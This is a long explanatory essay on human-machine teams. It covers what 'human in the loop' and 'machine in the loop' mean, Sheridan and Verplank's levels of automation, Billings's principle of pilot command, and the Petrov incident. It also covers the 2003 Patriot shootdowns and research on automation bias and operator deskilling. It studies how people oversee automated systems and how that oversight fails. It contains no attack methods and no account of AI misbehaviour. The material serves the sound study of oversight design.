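# Keeping Humans in the Loop and Keeping Machines in the Loop: Who Decides in Human-Machine Teams

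## What does it mean to have a human, or a machine, in the loop?

A human-machine team is a group of people and machines that depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal, such as a pilot and an autopilot, or a radiologist and a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan. Every such team needs to settle who decides. For decades the standard answer has been to keep a human in the loop, which means, roughly, that a person should approve, supervise or be able to stop what the machine does. A second view is that, because people fail too, the machine should also be kept in the loop, as a participant that informs people, warns them about their mistakes and sometimes acts in their place.

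The two slogans are best taken as names for outlooks rather than as quotations. The title of a March 2022 symposium at Stanford, *Putting AI in the Critical Loop*, is close to "keeping machines in the loop". Its organisers expected human-machine teams to perform best as mutually beneficial partnerships. Pasquini (2024), in *NRL Researchers Release "Putting AI in the Critical Loop" Book*, announced a book of the same name, which researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory helped to write.

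### Where a person can enter a loop

In engineering, a control loop is a cycle of measuring, deciding and acting. With a simple thermostat, for example, a thermometer (the sensor) measures the temperature of a room. A switch (the controller) compares the reading with the temperature someone has chosen, and turns on a boiler (the actuator) if the room is too cold. The warmer room changes the next reading, and this feedback makes the system a loop. Engineers call the controller's rule a control law. If *r* is the chosen temperature and *y* the measured one, the law might be to turn the boiler on when *y* < *r* − 0.5, turn it off when *y* > *r* + 0.5, and otherwise leave it as it is.

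A person can enter the loop at several points. A householder can set the goal by choosing *r* and leave the rest to the thermostat, or replace the controller by reading the thermometer and working the boiler by hand. A thermostat could also send a request to the householder's phone and wait for approval each time before firing the boiler.

An autopilot that holds an aircraft's altitude uses an altimeter, a flight computer, and motors that move the surfaces on the tail. The pilot dials in an altitude, watches the instruments and can disconnect the system. This is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine and monitors it while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. A pilot who flies by hand is the controller.

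The same structure appears in artificial intelligence. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, match the terms of control theory with those of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial, error and reward. The controller becomes an "agent", the control law a "policy", and the measurement an "observation". *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) also describes an automated AI system as a circuit in which sensors record the environment, an algorithm turns the data into a result, and the result serves as a command that changes the environment. Its definition of "human in the loop" is much broader than a place in that circuit and includes human oversight at any stage of a system's life, from data collection and model design to daily use.

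### Being informed and being in control

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an information loop from a control loop. A person in an information loop receives information, often along with many other people, and is not normally expected to act. A colleague who asks to be "kept in the loop" wants to be in this kind of loop, by getting copies of the emails. In a control loop, what the person does changes what happens next. A householder who receives a monthly record of when the boiler fired is only in an information loop.

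A person can also be in the control loop without the information needed to make a judgement. The campaign group Article 36 has described a weapon operator who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else about the situation. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a critique by a US Army lawyer, discusses this example. The operator is in the control loop because the weapon cannot fire without the button press. Automation can take over either control or monitoring. An autopilot flies the plane and leaves the pilot to monitor, while a warning system does some of the monitoring and leaves the pilot to fly.

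### In, on and out of the loop

The usual three terms differ in whether the machine waits for a person's approval before it acts and whether a person can stop it in time.

| Term | Does the machine wait for approval? | Can a person stop it in time? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Yes | Yes, by refusing | A flight computer proposes a new route and follows it only after the pilot accepts |
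| Human on the loop | No | Yes | An autopilot holds altitude while the pilot watches, ready to disconnect it |
| Human out of the loop | No | No | A drone that has lost its radio link carries on with its programmed flight |

A person is on the loop only if they can notice what the machine is doing, understand it and reach the switch before the action becomes irreversible. The same pilot supervising the same autopilot may therefore be on the loop at cruising height but not just before touchdown, when the same fault may leave no time to respond.

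Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divides robotic weapons into three types. With a human in the loop, the robot selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both on its own, but an operator can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input. The report also counts a weapon as "fully autonomous" if its operator is nominally on the loop but supervises it so little that the human is in effect out of the loop.

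The right choice among the three arrangements depends on the task. Hobbs and Li consider human approval suitable for discrete actions that are far apart in time, such as planning a trajectory. They prefer a human on the loop where people cannot decide fast enough to approve every step, and allow a human out of the loop where regular communication is impossible, as it may be for a distant spacecraft. For driving, Merat (2019) defines the terms by whether the driver physically controls the car and how much monitoring of the situation the system requires and permits, whereas the other definitions use approval.

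A harder problem is that the answer depends on which loop is meant. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study, uses the lift as an example. If the task is to move the lift up and down on request, no human is in the loop, because the lift operators have gone. If the task includes deciding when to call the lift and where to send it, the passenger is in the loop and makes most of the decisions. DiNapoli finds the same ambiguity in adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is *on* the loop that manages speed and distance, but *in* the larger loop that includes steering and choosing to switch the system on.

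If the loop is defined broadly enough, the terms no longer exclude anything. DiNapoli cites the jurist James Baker, who holds that a human is always in the loop somehow, since a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine. DiNapoli also cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, who counts a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. Both could be describing the same drone on the same mission. Saying that a human is in the loop is therefore incomplete without specifying the decision, such as which route to take, whether to approve a loan, or whether to fire.

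The terms also don't measure how well the person does the job. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. The definition covers people whom others would place "on" the loop. It deliberately doesn't require the person to be effective because, they argue, lawmakers often insert people into automated processes without making sure that they can succeed. DiNapoli complains that the label fits equally well whether the human is "awake or asleep at the switch". His example is the US Army's C-RAM, a gun system that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, which by the first question puts a human in the loop. But the operator has so little time that a former operator described the task as close to the limit of human reaction, and some critics place the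 human outside the loop. Those who call for "meaningful human control" try to supply the missing standard by asking that a person's part in a decision be informed, timely and effective as well as formal.

### Two senses of "machine in the loop"

In its weak sense, the phrase means that people decide and the machine advises. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of this sense, using two examples. In the first, a system recommends videos, and people correct it when it shows something inappropriate. The system takes in the correction but still chooses what to show next. In the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a patient with a painful knee. A program points out that the patient has diabetes and suggests reconsidering. The physician may reply that the acute pain must come first, or she may learn that the patient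 never told her about the diabetes and change the prescription.

In both cases, a person and a program exchange information before something happens, but a different party has authority in each. Natarajan and colleagues reserve "human in the loop" for the video case, where the AI decides and people guide it, and call the medical case "AI in the loop". They also offer a simple test, which is to imagine removing the AI. The physician's practice would still exist.

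A designer's concerns depend on who decides. When the AI decides, measures such as accuracy capture much of how well the system works, and the system needs some way to judge whether the people who correct it are reliable or malicious. When a person decides, an accurate program may still do no good, because the person may ignore or misread it. A fair test therefore compares the outcome of the whole process, such as the patient's health, with and without the program. Natarajan and colleagues also observe that one kind of system can sit inside the other. For example, general diagnosis is not a well-defined task suited to automation, but it includes some that are, such as checking whether two drugs interact.

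Their classification is less clear in borderline cases than the opening examples suggest. They class fraud detection as automation with a human in the loop, and describe it as a program that flags suspicious transactions for humans to confirm. If nothing happens to an account until a person confirms the flag, it is hard to see why the program counts as the decision-maker. Who decides depends on whether a flagged payment goes through or stays blocked when nobody responds.

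Sources also use these labels in conflicting ways. *Human In The Loop*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, applies the phrase to decision-support tools that make recommendations while a human makes the final determination. Natarajan and colleagues call this same arrangement AI in the loop. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that "human-in-the-loop" often refers to interactive training, in which people's input improves a model, and that "machine-in-the-loop" or "algorithm-in-the-loop" refers to advice that a person may accept or reject. *AI in the Loop* (2022), an announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, used its title phrase for a future in which people remain in charge. The weak sense is thus another way of describing human authority.

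In its strong sense, "machine in the loop" means that the machine may also object or take over. Hobbs and Li call the general design run time assurance. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, issues commands. A second, simpler system, whose workings engineers fully understand, checks each command against safety limits and alters any that would break them. Their main example is a system on the F-16 fighter that monitors the aircraft's position relative to the ground and, if a crash is imminent, takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. To play this part, a machine needs takeover authority, which is a designed power to act against or in place of the person at the controls. It does not need to be intelligent, and the F-16 system contains no machine learning.

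The two questions used to classify the human's position can also classify the machine's. The first is whether the person can act only if the machine allows it, as in a car that will not shift out of "park" until the driver presses the brake. The second is whether the machine can stop an act already under way. The F-16 system can, which puts the machine on the loop and the pilot under its supervision. A machine that can only object has less power, since it warns the person or asks for a second confirmation, and the person may still go ahead. Whether a machine with such powers is a teammate or only an elaborate tool remains in dispute. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, would accept the language of teams only if people keep ultimate authority.

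### The charge of "humanwashing"

Some critics would drop the vocabulary of loops altogether. Wilson and colleagues accept that a loop describes robot control well. Their example is a 1978 drawing by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors of a remotely operated undersea machine. In the drawing, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to actuators. If the circuit is extended to a person on the surface, that person is literally in the loop.

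Most decision systems, they argue, have no such circuit. A program that scores loan applications, for example, takes data from a bank, an employer and a credit agency. Its result goes to a loan officer and then to the applicant, and does not routinely return to those sources. A person who reviews the score is at one point along a path. Saying she is "in the loop" leaves out what determines whether her review is useful: whether she sees the score before or after forming her own view, what information she has that the program lacks, and whether the result takes effect unless she stops it. Reversing the phrase, to put the computer in the loop and the human at the centre, does not help in their view, because it keeps the image of a loop and still reduces a complex arrangement to a position on a line.

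They allow one exception, which is that the process is a loop when people correct a model and the model learns from the corrections. But these learning loops are meant to improve the model, not to provide oversight, and the decision systems now in service mostly use models that have finished training.

Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase "human in the loop" does harm because it reassures without informing. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. A vendor mentions a human in the loop, and the buyer infers a safety that nobody has demonstrated. They also see a legal temptation to add a nominal reviewer, because some rights under the European Union's data-protection law apply only when a decision is based "solely on automated processing", and such a reviewer may be enough to take a system out of that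 category. Journalists have noticed the same vagueness. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, reported that technology leaders promise there will always be humans in the loop, although it remains unsettled who these people are, what the loop is and where they fit into it.

This argument is persuasive about what the phrase fails to convey, but its claim about how vendors behave so far rests on an analysis of language. Wilson and colleagues do not count misleading claims, and they leave to future work the surveys and workplace studies that would show what reviewers do, including how often they overrule the machine. The argument is also weaker for systems that act repeatedly on the same surroundings. A video recommender, for example, receives its viewers' clicks as new data. A software agent runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. A person who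 must approve each command before it runs is in a loop in Sheridan's sense, including the return path.

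## Where did the rule of keeping a human in the loop come from?

The phrase "human in the loop" began as a description. Engineers who designed flight controls had to predict how an aircraft would behave with a person at the stick, so they included the person in the same diagrams as the motors and gyroscopes. The rule that a person *ought* to be in the loop owes more to custom and ideas about responsibility than to the engineers' equations.

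### The pilot as a component

By 1967 "man in the loop" was a common enough term in flight control that NASA used it as the title of one volume in a series of design manuals. In that volume of *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, Smith (1967) explained how pilots came to be in the loop. Early aircraft needed a pilot's constant corrections to stay stable. Autopilots later took over that work, and the pilot became mainly a manager. Missiles had developed with nobody aboard, but engineers were now making them less automatic so that people could take part.

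To predict how a pilot and a rocket would behave together, Smith used a transfer function, which is a formula relating what goes into a component to what comes out. The pilot's input is the error on a display, such as how far the nose has drifted from the planned direction. The output is a movement of the controls. If the error swings back and forth at a rate ω, the pilot's response is roughly

*Y* = *K* · e^(−jωτ) · (1 + jω*L*) / [(1 + jω*M*)(1 + jω*N*)]

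Here j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing. *K* is the gain, or how strongly the pilot reacts to an error of a given size, and is usually between 1 and 100. The reaction delay τ is normally 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. *L* (up to 2.5 seconds) measures how much the pilot responds to the trend of the error, and *M* (up to 20 seconds) measures how much the pilot smooths out the error. *N* (about 0.1 seconds) measures how sluggish the pilot's muscles are.

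When the error changes very slowly, every factor except *K* is close to 1, and the pilot pushes in proportion to the error. The delay matters when the error changes fast. If the error reverses every 0.2 seconds and the pilot's delay is also 0.2 seconds, each push arrives just after the error has changed sign and makes it worse.

Smith knew that a pilot is an unusual component. The formula doesn't account for all of a pilot's behavior, and the part it leaves out varies with the task. Pilots also adjust their own gain and timing without thinking, but this can take 15 to 30 seconds, which may be too long in an emergency. An automatic controller reacts to the present error, while a person compares the desired state with the one that will result if nothing changes, and plans ahead.

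Smith saw two possible roles for the pilot. In one, the pilot replaces the automatic controller and steers by hand, which is barely possible on a large rocket. In the other, the rocket can fly itself, and the pilot watches, adds corrections or takes over. Smith preferred the second, an early form of what people now call "on the loop".

Smith wrote that the pilot gets so much authority because a person who is present is, "by convention, given command authority over the system". Command requires the means to interrupt any automatic function. A pilot who may have to take over a function must follow it closely, and designers then reason that somebody who is following it anyway may as well perform it. As a result, Smith observed, pilots can end up with jobs that automatic systems could have done efficiently.

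### What people and machines each do better

The question of how to divide work between people and machines was older than the space programme. The psychologist Paul Fitts had worked on it for the US Air Force, where a report based on one of his chapters discussed the design of controls in terms of "man as a link in a control system". In 1951 he led a group of ten psychologists who advised the US government on a future air traffic control system. The system could be fully automatic, with people mainly monitoring it, or people could run it with better equipment. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951) listed the strengths of people and machines to help planners choose.

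They concluded that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing information for long periods and recalling the relevant parts, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were faster and more powerful, and were better at routine work, storing information briefly, deduction and doing many things at once.

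Fitts and colleagues doubted that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down, though readers often take the list as an argument for keeping people in charge. They suggested that engineers seriously consider systems in which machines "would monitor men and prevent them from making dangerous mistakes". Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, warned in his foreword that some readers would dispute this, and said that experiments could settle it. The idea of machines checking humans was thus already under discussion in 1951, alongside that of humans checking machines.

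*Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a much later book by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, calls the list obviously out of date because sensors and computers now outperform people in several categories where it rated humans better. Participants at international meetings have failed to agree on a replacement.

A deeper objection is that the list treats people and machines as interchangeable, as if a designer could move a task from one column to the other without changing anything else. Suppose a computer takes over spotting aircraft on conflicting paths because it calculates faster. Controllers who no longer work out where each aircraft is heading may know less about the traffic when a problem calls for their judgement. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) call the belief that a machine can take over one task without affecting the others the "substitution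 myth". Crootof and colleagues later extended the criticism to lawmakers.

Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, draws on years of teaching engineers to offer an explanation for why the list has lasted. Engineers are trained to remove variability from a system, and many regard the human as a mere disturbance, so a list of tasks that machines do better gives them a reason, possibly a bad one, to design the human out. Cummings would still allocate tasks between humans and machines, but according to how much uncertainty the tasks involve and how reliable the sensors are. A computer is well suited to holding an aircraft steady, but the decision to land on the Hudson River in 2009, after an airliner had lost both engines, needed the captain's experience. Cummings adds that the aircraft's automation helped to hold the right glide.

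### Ten levels, and the step from approval to veto

Sheridan returned to the question with William Verplank in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated undersea machines. Nobody could yet build a robot that could do this work alone, and doing everything by hand was tedious and prone to error, so Sheridan and Verplank described a range of arrangements in between. They did so partly to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not.

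Their scale has ten levels. To see how the levels differ, imagine an undersea robot at a leaking pipe with twelve valves. The decision is which valve to close.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. The operator studies the video, picks a valve and closes it by remote control |
| 2 | Lists all twelve valves |
| 3 | Narrows the list to three |
| 4 | Recommends valve 7 |
| 5 | Recommends valve 7 and closes it if the operator approves |
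| 6 | Announces that it will close valve 7 in 30 seconds unless the operator forbids it |
| 7 | Closes valve 7, then tells the operator |
| 8 | Closes valve 7 and tells the operator only if asked |
| 9 | Closes valve 7 and tells the operator only if it calculates that this is worthwhile |
| 10 | Closes valve 7 and takes no account of the operator |

At levels 5 and 6 the operator sees the same recommendation and has the same right to refuse it. If the operator doesn't answer, perhaps because they are busy with another robot or the cable to the surface has failed, the valve stays open at level 5 but closes at level 6, where silence counts as permission.

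This is the boundary between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. At level 6, the operator is on the loop only if 30 seconds is long enough to check the computer's choice. From level 7 upwards, the operator can't find out in time to prevent the action, and so is out of the loop for that decision. Level 5 is not always the safer design. If the leak is severe and the computer usually picks the right valve, waiting for an absent operator could do more damage than an occasional mistake.

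Sheridan and Verplank meant their levels of automation to apply much more narrowly than later readers assumed. Johnson and colleagues point out that the title of the original table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". The table ran to three pages, with separate columns for the person's and the computer's functions. Later writers usually reproduced only a short list about the computer, and they applied it to whole systems. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he and Verplank had expected, and he added in his later book that they had never meant the levels in the 1978 report as guidance for design.

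The levels also do not always run from less machine power to more. At level 3 the operator still chooses, but an operator with no other source of information cannot choose a valve that the computer left off the list. Johnson and colleagues argue that in such a case the party that filters the options may hold more power than the party that selects one.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with part of this problem by dividing the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each with its own level of automation. The undersea robot might search for oil and locate the leak without help, but only recommend a valve and leave the operator to turn it with a joystick. It would have high automation in the first two functions, a middling level in the third and almost none in the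 last, differences that a single rating such as "level 4" would hide.

Unlike the 1978 scale, the new model was openly practical. Parasuraman and colleagues offered it as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, and warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Johnson and colleagues reply that four functions are still not enough, because a designer also needs to know what the person and the machine need from each other. For example, an operator who approves a choice of valve needs the computer's reasons and its degree of confidence, while the computer needs information about constraints that only the operator may be aware of, such as a diver working near valve 7.

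### Billings puts the pilot in command

A scale of levels doesn't imply that a person should be in charge, but civil aviation had by then made this an explicit principle in response to accidents. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA memorandum, reviewed automation's mixed record. Since 1975, automatic warnings of rising ground had sharply reduced the number of airliners that crews flew into terrain while fully in control. But other accidents involved the automation itself or the way crews relied on it. In two crashes, at Detroit and Dallas, crews apparently failed to check that the aircraft was properly set up for take-off, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them did not work. The airlines' trade association complained that the industry had no scientific philosophy for deciding which tasks to give the pilot and which to give the machine.

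Billings proposed a chain of requirements. The human operator must be in command. To command effectively, the operator must be involved, either by actively helping to fly the aircraft or by managing whoever or whatever is flying it. To be involved, the operator must be informed. The operator must also be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail. The automation must therefore behave predictably, since people can recognise a fault only if they know what normal behaviour looks like.

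Billings gave two kinds of reason for the first link. One was responsibility. Pilots bear "the ultimate responsibility" for safety, and US regulations give them "essentially unlimited authority" to meet it. Billings called this axiomatic. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, an article on air traffic management, the safety researcher Dekker recalls Billings saying in conversation that you cannot "hold someone responsible for something over which they don't have full authority".

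Billings's other reason was that people can handle unexpected situations more flexibly than computers. Weather is not fully predictable, and aircraft and computers sometimes fail in ways that no designer foresaw. One of his examples was a United Airlines DC-10 that suffered a catastrophic engine failure in 1989. The crew lost their normal flight controls and steered towards Sioux City using the thrust of the remaining engines. Billings argued that people are good at picking out signals amid noise, reasoning under uncertainty and forming abstractions, and that computers could match their flexibility only in narrow, well-understood domains.

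The argument from ability is a comparison with the computers of 1991, so it weakens wherever machines improve. The argument from responsibility is more durable because it doesn't depend on who performs better, but it rests on the assumption that the pilot must answer for the result. A legislator could shift some of that responsibility to the manufacturer or the airline. The pilot's authority was already limited in practice in 1991, when Billings noted that some new airliners prevented pilots from flying outside a preset range of speeds and attitudes.

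Billings admitted that much in his memorandum was open to argument. He compared automation to architecture, as an art as well as an engineering discipline, and did not present his principles as experimental findings. Besides keeping the human in command, he wrote that the automation must be able to monitor the pilot, because people fail unpredictably too, and that each must know what the other intends. Later uses of the rule often keep the pilot's command but leave out these other requirements.

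The approach spread beyond aircraft. *Development of a framework of human-centered automation for the nuclear industry* applied his framework to the control of power plants, citing the concern that automation designed around the technology would cause new kinds of human error.

### The false alarm of 1983

Supporters of the rule most often tell the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from satellites watching for American missile launches. The system reported one launch, then four more, with high confidence. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles came. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rockets.

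Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. The satellite system was also new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing in the minutes that followed. He used knowledge about how a war would probably start, which the warning program lacked. Fitts and Billings expected people to make this kind of contribution.

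But the story is weaker evidence for having humans approve machine decisions than its retellings suggest. Neither the computer nor Petrov could launch anything. His job was to report, and the political and military leaders above him would decide whether to retaliate. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported an attack. The episode does show that a person can usefully stop a false alarm from passing up a chain of command, and that an independent second sensor helps.

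It is also weak evidence of how often other people would do the same. Petrov thought that his civilian education had mattered, and that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the warning on. Weeks earlier, on 1 September 1983, Soviet officers and a fighter pilot had tracked a Korean airliner that strayed into their airspace and, with people making the decision at every step, shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. A fair test of the rule would count the errors people make as well as those they catch, and two famous cases cannot provide that count.

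Petrov's story became widely known only in the 1990s, after aviation had adopted its principle of human command. It gave the rule a memorable example in which the danger was war rather than the loss of a single aircraft.

### From cockpits to drones

Weapons engineers had used "man in the loop" for years in a sense close to Smith's, to describe missiles that an operator steered towards a target by watching video. As armed drones spread after 2001, the phrase's emphasis shifted from steering to the decision to fire, because a drone can hold its own course and height.

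Staffing was a reason not to require human approval. A drone has no crew aboard, but a Predator or Reaper, the main American armed drones of the period, needed a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, with other crews to relieve them on long flights. Drones save staff only when one person can look after several aircraft. If each aircraft needs attention for a fraction *f* of the time, one operator can handle at most 1/*f* of them. The limit is three aircraft if each needs 20 minutes of attention an hour, and ten if each needs six minutes. A simple way to reduce *f* is to let the aircraft act without waiting for approval.

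The US Air Force drew this conclusion in 2009 in its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*. It wanted one pilot to control several aircraft, and expected that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how certain decisions were carried out, rather than "in the loop". It also foresaw machines making some combat decisions within legal and policy limits, but said political and military leaders would have to resolve the legal and ethical questions before machines could be allowed to make lethal decisions.

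In November 2012, Human Rights Watch used the same vocabulary for the opposite purpose. *Losing Humanity* classified weapons by the human's place in the loop to argue for a treaty banning fully autonomous ones. The step from level 5 to level 6 on a scale for undersea robots now bore on whether a machine could be allowed to kill without a person's decision. Not all governments' rules draw the line at that step.

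Human Rights Watch does not count nominal supervision as being "on the loop," which matters for the Air Force's plan. Each additional aircraft an operator supervises leaves less attention for the others, so adding aircraft could take the operator "out of the loop" without any change to the software or to the operator's formal right to intervene.

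## Why do people who supervise machines miss the machines' errors?

An operator who supervises ten drones may miss a fault because there is too much to watch. But people also miss faults when they supervise a single machine and have little else to do. Their attention fades when almost nothing happens, their skills decay without practice, and they lose track of work they no longer do themselves. They may also accept the machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

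### What automation leaves for people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, brought most of these problems together in a five-page paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, where a computer holds temperatures and flows at set values and an operator watches from a control room.

The argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer can't automate, whether or not they add up to a sensible job. Typically, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

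Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Much of the difference lies in gain and timing, which Smith had put into a formula for the pilot. These skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching may have become a novice again. Takeovers can also require more skill than ordinary operation did, because they usually happen when something has already gone wrong.

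Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge of the plant. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The operators of the first automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge worried that these plants depended on those old skills, which later operators would never acquire.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process has been doing and where it is heading. Operators who ran processes by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. An operator who must respond to an alarm within a minute doesn't have time to do that.

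Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth, in which people looked out for rare signals, and concluded that nobody can watch an almost unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. This is a strong reading, since Mackworth's observers missed more signals as time passed but still caught some. But even a moderate fall in detection matters when the signal warns of a failing reactor. An alarm can replace the observer, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

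Automation can also hide a fault. Suppose someone leaves a window open in a room with a thermostat. The boiler runs longer and the room stays warm, so nobody notices until a colder night, when the boiler can't keep up. In the same way, a plant's automatic controls may compensate for a developing fault until the fault is too large for them to correct.

Even operators who never got tired would face one of the problems Bainbridge described. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot repeat its calculations in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve it. This is less of a problem where checking a decision is easier than making it. For example, a driver who could not work out the shortest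 route across a city may still know that the proposed one crosses a closed bridge.

### Performance after the automation fails

Bainbridge made her argument without running an experiment of her own, but Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Their participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from a simulated expert system. Some participants decided by themselves, some received advice or approved the system's choices, and some left every decision to the system. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

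Participants who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They also had less situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. They took in the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to passively receiving solutions instead of actively working on the problem. Participants who had kept more control lost less situation awareness, which suggests that designers can reduce the problem without giving up automation.

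Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*, looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. They ranked each system by its degree of automation, using the four functions in the model by Parasuraman and colleagues. A system ranked higher if it did more of a function, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to deciding and acting. With more automation, routine performance clearly improved and people's workload tended to fall, but situation awareness also fell and people performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once a machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions, as the undersea robot would if it went from showing where the leak is to recommending valve 7.

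The meta-analysis summarised which effects were statistically significant, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is. Automation can also improve average performance even if performance drops when it fails. If it raises performance by 5 points in routine cases and lowers it by 40 in failures, the average improves as long as fewer than one case in nine is a failure. But the average may be the wrong measure if the failures are the cases in which people die.

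Skill loss appears too slowly to measure in an afternoon in a laboratory. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using a program to spot polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop, but a drop is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

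Software engineers report a similar worry. According to a summary of *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, the company's staff said that its AI model, Claude, let them work in unfamiliar areas while they lost depth in their own. Most could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, and supervising the rest took the same technical skills that they feared losing. These findings rest on the staff's impressions rather than on tests of their skill.

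### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base. Both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and a computer shows the operators what each tracked object appears to be.

The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The operators sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had failed. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they fired. By the usual definition a human was in the loop, because a person gave the command to fire.

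The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that headquarters had. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, trust the system and recognise generic threats, but had given little attention to false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

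Several of Bainbridge's conditions were present. The machine had turned raw radar data into a label, and the crew had neither the time nor the independent information to question it. They had practised responding to correct labels much more than spotting wrong ones. They had a general right to refuse, but it was of little use because they had no grounds for refusing in this case.

Other errors followed within days. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. On 2 April, near Karbala, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a missile, killing the pilot, Nathan White. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed to failures of electronic identification and poor sharing of information between units. It also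 criticised the system's largely automatic operation and called for operators to be more involved and have more control.

We cannot tell from the accidents how much the operators' psychology contributed and how much the bad data did. An alert, sceptical expert who saw the same screen and had the same minute to decide might have fired too. Waiting was also dangerous, because the crew might have died if the track had been a real missile. Slowing every decision down would have reduced mistaken firings but increased the risk of failing to stop a real missile, whereas working communications and narrower criteria would have made a false alarm easier to recognise.

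### Wrong advice from a trusted machine

Doctors reading scans usually have longer than the minute the Patriot crew had, and they can examine the evidence themselves, but wrong advice affects them too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

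| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures show how much a reader's answer can depend on the suggestion, but not how often a real product would mislead radiologists, because the researchers scripted the suggestions and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate.

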